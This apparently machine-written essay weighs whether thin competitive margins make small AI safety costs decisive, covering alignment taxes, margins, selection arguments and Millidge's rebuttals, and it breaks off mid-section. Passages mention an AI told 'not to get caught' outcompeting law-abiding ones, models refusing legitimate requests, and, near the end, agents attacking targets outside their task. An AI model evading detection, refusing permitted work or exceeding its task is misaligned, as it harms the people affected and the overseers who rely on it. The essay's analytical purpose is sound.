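# When thin competitive margins make a small safety cost decisive for AI developers

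## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Companies that build large AI models make them safer by, for instance, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running a second model to monitor the first, or holding back a finished model for some weeks of testing. The money, computing, performance or time a developer gives up in this way is its safety cost. Researchers usually call it the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax, meaning the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. An aligned system reliably does what its developers and users intend.

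Many writers on AI risk hold that competition makes even a very small safety cost unaffordable. Suppose two rival developers sell equally good models at the same price, and one adds a safeguard that makes its model 3 percent more expensive to run. If it raises its price by 3 percent, customers who see no other difference between the models will buy the other one. If it expects this, it will leave the safeguard out. Either way, the safeguard goes unused, even though it costs very little and the developer may have thought it well worth having.

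Two of the leading models of late 2026 had the same price. Businesses mostly pay for AI models by the token, which is often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which announces the company's model for the hardest work, gives a price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports the same two figures for the top model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. A job with a million tokens in and 200,000 out would cost $16 with either. A surcharge of 3 percent would bring that to $16.48, and a firm that spends a million dollars a year on such jobs would pay $30,000 more. But the comparison depends heavily on the premise that the models are "equally good". Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), a guide to these price lists, warns that equal prices do not make two models interchangeable, and that the same document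 can come to a different number of tokens in each. A difference of a few percent in the token count could cancel the surcharge or double it.

Milder versions of the claim are common and much easier to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first, and that a delay for extra testing puts market share at risk. The essay *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* describes the standard objection to costly safeguards as the worry that a rival will undercut any lab that takes on a large safety tax. The stronger claim is about small costs, which can reasonably mean up to about ten percent of price or computing, a few points on a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do), or a few weeks of delay. Ten percent is a natural ceiling because Jan Leike, then leader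 of OpenAI's safety team, used it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as his example of a cost that might already be prohibitive.

### Kinds of safety cost and a common unit

Leike's essay sorts safety costs into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability, where the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned one. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, in researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a raw model aligned enough to release. An earlier essay, AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divided competitiveness in nearly the same way, by whether a system can keep up with its competitors in performance, cost and date.

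Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3, but only about three by the time he wrote, because his team could reuse code and data. He did not expect that saving to last, since at some level of capability the old techniques stop working and developers need new ones. Alignment training also does not always impose a performance tax. It sometimes raised benchmark scores, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, which are hard to steer.

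Dollars, test scores and weeks cannot be added together, so Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to raise its performance from Z′ to Z. One simple way to improve performance with more computing is best-of-n, which means running a model n times on the same task and keeping the best answer. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100 percent.

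Leike's next example contains a slip. A model that needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of its tasks pays, he wrote, a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. But it would have run once on those tasks anyway. A commenter under *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a post about the essay on the forum LessWrong, did the full sum. Four runs on 10 percent of the tasks and one run on the other 90 percent make 130 percent of the original computing, so the tax is 30 percent. In general, a safeguard that multiplies the computing by n on a share f of all tasks (of equal size) adds

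f × (n − 1)

to the computing bill. Best-of-4 on 1 percent of tasks therefore costs 3 percent, the same as the safeguard of the two rival developers.

The formula also shows how a very expensive safeguard can add little to the average cost. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes reserving slow, costly and highly reliable systems for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Using a hundred times the computing on one action in a thousand raises total computing by about 10 percent. The proposal works only if a developer can identify those actions in advance, and according to the essay itself, it would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks.

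Leike's conversion assumes that developers can trade computing for performance fairly smoothly. In support of this, a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Three kinds of competitiveness* argues that one can trade performance against cost continuously in most cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applies a similar idea to monitoring a model's written reasoning. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, and OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". The assumption fits refusals less well. If a model's training leads it to refuse a legitimate request, three more attempts may all end in the same refusal, so the extra computing would not help that customer.

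Technical papers often use a narrower definition. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), compares reasoning performance J before and after that training:

Δ = J(after) − J(before)

If Δ is negative, its size is the safety tax; otherwise there is none. *Safety Tax* (2025) had given that name to the same kind of loss, the drop in a reasoning model's accuracy after safety training restored its refusals. Such measurements isolate the effect of the training well, but they leave out money and delay, and they don't measure how much a buyer would pay to avoid a drop in accuracy on a reasoning test.

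Whether a safety cost recurs also matters for competition. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, measures the tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capability, and lets the ratio change as a technology grows more powerful. Some safety problems, such as making building materials fire-resistant, have a solution that can be found once and then applied cheaply. Others, such as computer security, need continual work. Cotton-Barratt expects the typical ratio to peak while the research is unfinished and then settle at a lower level, and he thinks this long-run level is the one that will eventually matter for competition. A 10 percent tax in his sense may go entirely into research and add nothing to the cost of answering the next request, whereas a 10 percent tax in Leike's sense recurs with every request.

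### Two meanings of a thin margin

"Thin margins" can mean two things that are easily confused. One is a small competitive gap, where little separates a developer from its nearest rival in price, quality or timing. The other is a small profit margin, where little of the price is left after costs.

The competitive gap determines whether customers switch. Buyers compare products and have no particular reason to care what the seller earns. A 3 percent surcharge might settle the choice between two similar models, but it will hardly matter if one is far better for the buyer's purpose.

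The seller's profit margin determines whether it has to give the buyer that choice. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs $60 to run. A safeguard that adds 3 percent to running costs adds $1.80, so the developer can leave its price at $100 and keep $38.20 instead of $40. If the same work costs $98 to run, the safeguard raises the cost to $100.94, and the developer must raise its price or sell at a loss.

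A developer can have a narrow lead over its rivals or a thin profit margin without having both. Developers with near-identical models may all earn comfortable profits as long as none of them starts a price war, and each could then pay for the safeguard out of profit. A developer with a clearly better model may still lose money because the model is so expensive to run. It could not absorb the cost of the safeguard, but its customers would probably accept a slightly higher price. The claim is strongest when both margins are thin. Commoditization, in which buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and choose by price, tends to produce that combination because it first closes the competitive gap and then leads sellers to give up their profits through price cuts. Matching list prices, such as those of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are evidence of a narrow gap in price but don't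 show how much profit either developer makes.

### When a cost counts as decisive

A safety cost is decisive, not just harmful, if it causes a developer to lose most of its market, lose the race to build the next model, or drop a safeguard it could have afforded. Testing for each outcome requires different evidence.

Price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent, is the natural measure of the loss of customers. For a 3 percent price rise to drive away half of a developer's business, the elasticity has to be about 17, and for a 10 percent rise, about 5. The relevant elasticity is the response to one seller's price while its rivals hold theirs. This differs from the increase in what the whole market buys when every model gets cheaper, which is usually much smaller.

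How much a safety delay matters to the most capable developer depends on its lead, which is the time a rival needs to match its current model. Three weeks of extra testing would wipe out a two-week lead but use up little of a six-month lead. The effect also depends on what the winner gets. Even a short delay looks ruinous under a winner-take-all expectation, the belief that whoever reaches a certain capability first will gain most or all of the later rewards, but not if second place also brings large rewards.

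Dropped safeguards are the hardest to observe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its safety investment to improve its position and the others cut theirs to keep up, until all of them invest less than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same. The pressure would appear only in tests that companies shortened and protections that they weakened or never built, and not in sales figures, because no customers have moved and no company has fallen behind. But a missing safeguard proves little by itself, since the company may have found that it did not work or replaced it with something cheaper. It supports the claim only if the safeguard was useful and affordable and the company removed it because of competition.

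The same safeguard can also hurt a company in one area of competition and barely affect it in another. The company might lose impatient consumers to a rival whose chatbot refuses less, while its research stays ahead. Or a month's delay might make it lose the race but hardly any of its business customers.

### The three arenas

Much of the disagreement comes from arguments that carry evidence from one kind of competition into another. AI developers compete in at least three.

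One is the sale of model access to businesses through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and pay by use. On OpenAI's product page for developers, *GPT-6 Astra*, the price depends mainly on the number of tokens. A safeguard that uses tokens or computing can therefore raise the bill quite directly. Whether the customer leaves depends partly on the switching cost, which is the money, effort or history a customer loses by moving to a rival. Leike judged this cost to be particularly low for API models. Sellers also compete with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the model or sell access to it. According to Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, these models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. *The Latent Role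 of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by Nagle and Yue (2025), gives two opposite forecasts: a few firms take most of the market, or open models turn model access into a commodity. Both studies draw on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. Nagle and Yue estimate that it carries just under 1 percent of the market, and its customers may be unusually quick to move because they have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

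The consumer chatbot market works differently because most paying users have a flat subscription. Libnanews lists Anthropic's Claude plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, all with usage limits. Three percent of the cheapest plan is 60 cents. A company would more likely absorb that or tighten the limits a little than charge $20.60. Consumers notice safety measures mainly through refusals, slower answers or delayed features. Saved conversations and habit discourage them from switching more than money does.

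A developer racing to build the next model has no customers to lose yet, but its safety work takes computing power and time. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of joint work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models this formally. Each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how it fares against the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards among the prizes for the first mover.

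Leike points out that a model doing alignment research for its own developer avoids this pressure because it is not competing for buyers, so a large performance tax may be tolerable. If that research would otherwise cost 1 percent of the development budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000 percent raises that to 11 percent. Delay still matters, because if alignment research falls behind the growth of capabilities, the developer must either slow down or go ahead without it. Internal research and commercial products also share resources. A company that sells through an API, runs a chatbot and trains a successor model uses the same stock of chips for all three, so chips running a safeguard for current customers are not available for training.

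## The case that any lasting safety cost loses

A safeguard that ties up chips today also sets back the next model, and people who think developers can't sustain even tiny safety costs rely heavily on this. Their argument only requires the developer to fall slightly further behind in each round of an ongoing competition, not to lose customers as soon as it adds a monitor.

The argument assumes that rival developers have models of similar quality, that buyers see price and performance but not hidden risk, that buyers can easily switch suppliers, and that developers reinvest their revenue in better models, so a small disadvantage grows. If buyers react strongly enough to small differences, the first three conditions could ruin the higher-cost seller even without reinvestment. Reinvestment matters most when buyers react weakly, because it can turn a small loss now into a large one later.

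### Similar models and customers who can leave

Leike applied the argument to language models in 2022, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If all developers start from roughly equally capable models, a customer who cares about some capability has a reason to move to a rival whose less aligned model does better on it. He judged that even a 10 percent performance tax "might be prohibitive", because a developer that is 10 percent more expensive than its competitors could lose a lot of customers in the long run, especially for API products, which are easy to switch between.

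This was a well-placed insider's guess, and he gave no figures for how many customers would leave. He also limited it to markets where nobody enforces a common alignment standard. A cost that all rivals bear gives none of them an advantage over the others. He pointed out that a developer without competitors would also have reasons to avoid safety costs, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales. A monopolist might therefore drop some of the same safeguards.

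Leike's market example is image generators, which served consumers as well as businesses. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures, and more people adopted them. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. One difference was that Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, so people could use it without paying its developer.

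Even if the safety measures did drive users away, the case would be weak evidence about a 10 percent cost, because a filter that blocks a picture leaves the person who wanted it with nothing and doesn't affect other users. A developer might lose nearly all its customers in one line of work while the rest notice no difference, and an average would not show this.

### Risks that buyers don't see or don't bear

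A safeguard would be a selling point if buyers could see what it does and wanted to pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but much of this information stays inside the company. Public benchmarks do not make up for this. In one experiment the report describes, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same as those of more reliable models, so a buyer who compared only the scores would not have seen the difference.

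Even a fully informed customer might choose a cheaper, less safe model, because much of the harm falls on people who buy nothing. If someone uses a model to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim suffers the harm, not the seller or the customer. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure and add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

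Bengio and colleagues do not quantify the disadvantage that careful firms may face, and they note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence yet on how well these work over time. Such voluntary adoption does not fit easily with the idea that competition eliminates every safety cost. It is easier to explain if the measures are cheap, or if the companies expect their rivals to adopt them too.

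### The selection argument

The general idea is older than the market for language models. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) described what he called multipolar traps, in which people competing for one thing can compete better by sacrificing some other value. Those who do so prosper and the others die out, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. He called the force that seems to demand this Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Ruby and Ravid, in the AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Moloch*, classify the trap as a bad Nash equilibrium, a state that no participant can improve by changing course alone.

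Alexander illustrates it with a lake and a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so no farm makes a profit. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, the pollution stops and each farm makes $700. Then one farmer, Steve, unplugs his filter and makes $999, while the others make $699. Other farmers notice and start to unplug theirs. Once four hundred farms have stopped filtering, Steve makes $600, less than he did when everyone used a filter, and the farmers who still filter make $300.

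The price of the filter matters little. If every farm ran a filter that cost $2 a month, each would be left with $998 instead of nothing. But a farmer who looks only at his own accounts would unplug his, because he would save $2 and lose only $1 to his own pollution. He keeps it only if it costs less than his own share of the damage he does. This is why people who accept the selection argument aren't much reassured to hear that a safeguard costs only 3 percent.

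The number of competitors matters much more, and few companies can build the most capable models. If the lake had only four farms, each responsible for a quarter of the damage, one farm's waste would cost that farm $250 a month, and a $200 filter would pay for itself. A large AI developer likewise bears part of the harm from its own accidents, through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, though it is hard to say how much. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal with AI harms, partly because developers, application builders and users share the responsibility.

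The filters can disappear without any farm going bankrupt, because farmers copy a more profitable neighbour. Copying removes the filters much faster than bankruptcies among the careful farms would.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post written in reply, summarizes Alexander's view of business as the claim that companies under intense enough competition must give up every value except profit. It objects that perfect competition does not exist, and that people, unlike evolution, can see a bad outcome coming and act to prevent it. The first objection is serious for AI, though its strength depends on how alike the products are. The second is less reassuring, because a manager who foresees a slow loss of market share can argue for a common standard but can also drop the safeguard immediately.

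Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the argument from companies to the models themselves. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI models can meet all three, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy what sells. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will do better whenever it can profit from an undetected crime. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build unselfish AIs, others will build more selfish ones that outcompete them. He also expects customers to relax their own checks, because a human overseer looks like a needless expense after months without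 a mistake.

Hendrycks draws his evidence that competition has already eroded safety from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, were stronger and more versatile but much less transparent. Hendrycks grants that developers have some economic incentive to make models safer, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs it. This history supports him where safety requires a very large sacrifice in performance. It doesn't show what happens when the cost is small, because nobody could have made a system like AlphaZero as transparent as Deep Blue for an extra 3 percent.

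Another of his examples suggests the opposite. Microsoft used its monopoly to promote Internet Explorer, but people still abandoned the browser, partly because it had a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to security threats. Users in that market did hear about a safety defect, and it counted against the product.

### How a small disadvantage accumulates

Hendrycks bases his claim that selection works outside biology on the Price equation, a formula for how the frequency of a trait changes over time, which makes no mention of genes. For two developers that keep their habits, it reduces to multiplying each one's market share by its growth relative to the growth of the whole market. Suppose they start with half the market each, and each quarter the one with the safeguard grows by a factor 1 − d of its rival's growth. After t quarters its share is

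(1 − d)^t / (1 + (1 − d)^t)

If d is 3 percent, an even split becomes about 44 to 56 after two years and 35 to 65 after five. If one developer instead loses 3 percent once and both then grow equally fast, the split stays at about 49 to 51.

| Disadvantage of the developer with the safeguard | Its share after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 3 percent | 49% | 49% | 49% |
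| 1 percent each quarter | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 percent each quarter | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| 10 percent each quarter | 30% | 11% | 1% |

A developer with a lasting disadvantage eventually loses, however small the disadvantage, but this can take many years. At 3 percent a quarter, the developer would take about nine years to fall to a quarter of the market and eighteen to fall to a tenth. Even so, its revenue can grow quickly. If its rival grows by 20 percent a quarter, it grows by 16.4 percent, and after five years its revenue is about 21 times what it was at the start. Its investors might be content with that, but less so if they thought that only the largest developer would survive.

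A safeguard that adds 3 percent to running costs doesn't necessarily slow growth by 3 percent either. Suppose again that a developer charges $100 for work that costs $60 to run, reinvests the remaining $40, and grows by 20 percent a quarter. Suppose also that growth is proportional to reinvestment, which is surely too simple. If the developer keeps its price, the safeguard costs it $1.80 and lowers growth to 19.1 percent. After five years it still has 46 percent of the market. But if the work costs $90 to run and reinvesting the remaining $10 produces the same 20 percent growth, the safeguard takes $2.70 of that $10. Growth falls to 14.6 percent, and the developer's share after five years falls to 28 percent. A thin profit margin therefore makes the same safeguard far more damaging, even with the competitive gap unchanged. Money from outside investors would soften the effect if they accepted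 the lower profit.

All of this assumes that the competition lasts. It may end much sooner, for instance because a law imposes the safeguard on everyone, or because research reduces the safeguard's burden until the gap closes. Leike expected commercial competition to increase the pressure to reduce alignment taxes, and developers can respond by making safeguards less burdensome as well as by using fewer of them. If a race to some decisive capability ends the competition within two years, a 44 to 56 split probably won't decide the outcome, which would depend more on who was ahead at the time. Race models study this situation.

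Hendrycks answers this by arguing that selection depends on the number of generations, not the time they take, and that AI systems that design their successors could go through many generations very quickly. If each generation took a month, twenty would take less than two years. But this helps his case only if the safeguard causes the full 3 percent loss in every generation. Splitting a quarterly loss of 3 percent into three monthly losses of 1 percent leaves the total loss almost the same.

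### What evidence could refute the argument

The time rivals take to match a new model is a test of the premise that models are similar. A lead of many months would refute the premise for the race to build the next model. For businesses using an API, such a lead would refute it only if the leading model were also clearly better at their own work. How these businesses respond to benchmark scores can help show whether it is.

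If business customers insist on tested safeguards or pay extra for them, they can see the risk, or at least care about it. The harm to outsiders would remain, since these customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

The assumption that customers readily switch providers is easiest to test in the API market, where prices are public and change often. If a seller raised its price by 3 percent and kept nearly all its customers, that would be strong evidence against the assumption. Chatbot users might behave quite differently, and settling the question for them requires data on whether they stay with the product they know.

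Data on profit margins and funding test the premise about reinvestment by showing whether paying for a small safeguard would hold back the next model.

The histories of companies that accepted a safety cost test the conclusion more directly, though other differences between the companies can mislead, as with DALL·E 2. Defenders of the argument can also answer any such company's success by saying that not enough time has passed. To make a testable forecast, they have to say how large the disadvantage is. If it is 3 percent a quarter, a developer that still had half the market after five years would clearly contradict them. If it is a tenth of a percent a quarter, they would expect the developer to have 49.5 percent, which no one could distinguish from no effect using sales figures.

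## The case that the market absorbs small safety costs

A disadvantage can accumulate only if the safeguard creates one, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) that many constraints on AI systems would not. He thinks people are far too quick to dismiss safety methods that limit what a model can do, and he gives reasons related to the product, the market and the law.

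### Constraints that customers pay for

Millidge's first objection is that a developer can limit one ability without limiting others, and that the limit is often what makes the product worth buying. A raw language model continues whatever text a user types. It can produce almost anything, but Millidge considers it close to useless for most commercial work. Training it to follow instructions rules out most of that text, but a much larger share of what remains is useful. He thinks customers are right to give up range for reliability, as they often do.

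His case is easiest to check with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then trained the language model to write answers that the second model scored highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

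The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on requests that customers had sent through OpenAI's API. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The last stage of InstructGPT's training took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Leike's measure of extra computing was negative on these requests, because a model less than a hundredth of the size already gave answers the contractors preferred.

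RLHF at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in reversed most of the decline, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues were concerned about these losses because a technique that reduced performance too much "might not see adoption".

The result is also better evidence about helpfulness than about safety. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required it to keep to a given text, which plainly benefits the customer. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful ones. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. Leike,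 who helped lead the work, adds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the preference figures leave out the effect of content restrictions, which may make a model less useful when it refuses a legitimate request.

### Can a safety cost be negative?

The LessWrong wiki entry *Alignment Tax* treats an alignment tax of zero as the best possible case, because nobody would then have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. Other writers on the forum hope for a negative tax, where the safety technique itself makes the model more capable. Their main example is RLHF, which the leading developers all adopted, probably less from fear of catastrophe than because they could not have competed without it. If researchers found a technique that helped prevent really dangerous behaviour and improved models as much as RLHF did, even a company that cared only about profit would have to use it.

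Whether the safety cost is negative depends on which models are compared. Suppose that training a model to be helpful raises what customers will pay by 50 percent of the raw model's value, and training it to refuse dangerous requests reduces that gain by 2 points. A model with both kinds of training is worth 48 percent more than the raw model. But a rival can copy the helpfulness training, leave out the refusal training and gain the full 50 percent, so the refusals still cost 2 points. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 could not have isolated this loss, because GPT-3 had neither kind of training.

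The main weakness in the argument from useful constraints is that it covers only the safeguards that customers value. Developers will adopt those anyway, so the dispute is about safeguards that customers don't value, such as refusing to help a paying customer with something dangerous or spending weeks testing for harm to people who will never use the product.

A technique that improves the model still has an opportunity cost if the same money would have bought a bigger improvement elsewhere. And even if most alignment work improved models enough to justify its cost, the easiest way to build a very powerful system might still be an unsafe one. Supporters of the idea accept that trade-offs would remain, but they claim that a good technique lets a developer have more of both safety and performance than before. That seems right about RLHF, but it leaves open how the developer will then choose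 between the two.

### Reliability as a selling point

More recent evidence comes mainly from sales to businesses, and mainly from one company, Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded it partly because they thought OpenAI cared too much about products and too little about safety. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what large firms want to buy, because businesses value trust and reliability. In its *Safety and Security info sheet* for customers, Anthropic advertises fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. These all benefit the buyer. An advertisement can't show how much customers would pay for these benefits, and this one gives no reason to expect that they would pay to protect anyone else.

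VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* reports that Anthropic receives 40 percent of what businesses spend on language models and OpenAI 27 percent. It attributes Anthropic's lead to its model Claude being more predictable, not smarter. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (2025) also relied on a Menlo survey, so the two reports are not independent. VentureBeat's explanation is weaker than its figures. One executive it cites, from a health marketing firm, keeps going back to Claude because he likes how it writes, which is a different reason from predictability.

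The venture capital firm a16z surveyed business buyers, and its report *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* instead attributes Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, far more than were using its older, cheaper models. Customers who wanted only a careful supplier could have saved money by staying with an older Claude, although the new models may well have been more reliable too.

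Buyers seem to notice Anthropic's reputation for safety. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink reports a Morning Consult survey in which Anthropic was the least prominent of eight brands in buyers' minds, with a share of about 2 percent, but its relative strengths were auditable governance and reliability. Buyers may associate Anthropic with good governance without being willing to pay more for it or accept a slightly worse model. Anthropic's growth counts against the idea that a reputation for safety drives business customers away, but it doesn't show whether they would stay if a safeguard made Claude 3 percent more expensive without benefiting them.

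### Abilities that nobody would pay for

Some safeguards may cost little because they remove something no customer wants. Millidge's example is very long-range planning. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI built to make paperclips kills everyone so that it can make more paperclips over billions of years. No business today would pay extra for a model that plans so far ahead, so a developer could remove the ability at almost no cost.

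A reader who replied to the essay on LessWrong thought the trouble would start much sooner. Better planning is worth money "all the way from minutes to years", so developers have a reason to keep extending it, even if going too far would eventually destroy the value. Another reader asked how anyone would impose the limit and doubted it would be enough, because an AI that planned only three months ahead might still treat people as a threat to its plans for those months.

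One suggestion in the replies was to make the model discount later rewards heavily. If a reward loses 10 percent of its weight with every month of delay, a result ten years away counts for about three millionths of an immediate one, which practically rules out plans that long. But a result one year away keeps only 28 percent of its weight, and many businesses would want a model that gives next year's results more weight than that. Millidge is probably right that ruling out only extremely long plans would cost little. The cost of a limit that protects people depends on how short it has to be, which nobody knows yet.

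### Being able to pay and being willing to

Millidge's market argument applies to all safeguards, including those that customers don't value. He points out that a small cost drives a seller out of business only in an efficient market, where many sellers compete with no margin to spare. In early 2023 he expected a few large and rather conservative technology companies to dominate AI, and he saw plenty of slack. OpenAI had almost certainly held GPT-4 back for months before part of it appeared in Microsoft's Bing, and Google had many unreleased models. He predicted that the race between the large companies would soon settle into a "cosy and slow oligopoly".

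He was right that a small number of firms would lead, but so far wrong that competition among them would be cosy. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay from Second Thoughts, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI and the contest between them as too close to call. Developers were also cutting prices that year.

Even in a comfortable oligopoly, a company that can absorb a safety cost may decide not to. Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion a year and spends $600 million running its models. A safeguard that adds 3 percent to running costs would cost $18 million a year, which the developer can easily afford from its $400 million profit. If the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and such an accident would cost the company $500 million, it saves the company an average of $10 million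 a year. A developer that cares only about profit will not spend $18 million to save $10 million, even if the accident would cost other people $5 billion and the safeguard would save them an average of $100 million a year.

The developer in this example has no rivals, so if it leaves the safeguard out, competition is not to blame, and less competition would not help. Slack lets managers who care about the $100 million spend $18 million on it without endangering the company, which managers of a firm with no profit can't do. The argument from slack therefore counts against the claim that competition forces developers to drop small safeguards, but it gives little assurance that they will keep them. Money is also not the only obstacle, since, as a LessWrong reader noted, a safeguard is often an extra step that someone has to get right, and that is hard with or without competitors.

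Millidge came to rely less on slack. About a month after the essay, he wrote in *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) that "An oligopoly can pay an alignment tax; a competitive equilibrium cannot", and he doubted that AI would stay so centralized. By the end of 2025, he no longer thought slack was especially good for values. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argued that when competition eases, living things mostly drift, and that most directions of drift are bad. He was discussing evolution and future populations of AI systems, but something similar could happen in a company, where spare money might go to a larger model just as easily as to safety.

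In the same talk he gave a different answer to Alexander's Moloch. Competition in nature has not produced one perfect organism that displaced all the others, because when a species becomes very successful, others gain by specializing against it. Competition can also reward cooperation, since a group that works together beats individuals who fight each other. Kindness, a sense of justice and anger at cheats may have evolved in this way. Similarly, a careful company might survive alongside its rivals, and careless ones might eventually suffer for their reputation.

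But Millidge lists conditions for cooperation, among them roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. A few large developers that sell to the same customers year after year may meet these fairly well, though the memory condition is doubtful. If a company quietly drops a safeguard that outsiders never saw, they won't know it cheated until something goes wrong.

### Costs that governments impose on everyone

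Millidge's last argument is that governments can and should make every developer pay the alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it, such as helping groups of developers coordinate. A legal requirement is the strictest form of such coordination. Millidge does not consider this radical, since safety rules have slowed other industries much more severely, especially nuclear power.

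A common rule would remove the advantage of leaving the safeguard out, and it would also bind companies that could afford the safeguard but didn't want it. Some readers who replied to the essay doubted that governments could manage this. One asked what standard would identify a project that needs safety work, and what work the law should require. Another had so little faith in legislators that he expected regulation to do no net good, and perhaps to help the worst companies. A third thought rules would pass only if they benefited established firms in some way.

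Some established firms are fighting the rules instead. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, Meta has set up four political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, to oppose AI regulation by US states, and it plans to spend $65 million in 2026. Meta can evidently afford to spend tens of millions of dollars opposing safety rules.

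## The case that a winner-take-all race makes small delays decisive

Arguments about customers and profits matter less if developers are competing to be first to build an AI that can do AI research by itself. The first to succeed might improve its models so much faster than its rivals that they never catch up. Even a developer with loyal customers and a comfortable profit could then refuse to spend three more weeks on testing, because the delay might let a rival get there first and stay ahead. This reasoning depends on the expectation that the winner will take all, which may be mistaken but can still lead developers to drop safeguards.

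### A developer's account of the pressure

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads one of the leading AI companies, writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. He wants developers to slow down for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

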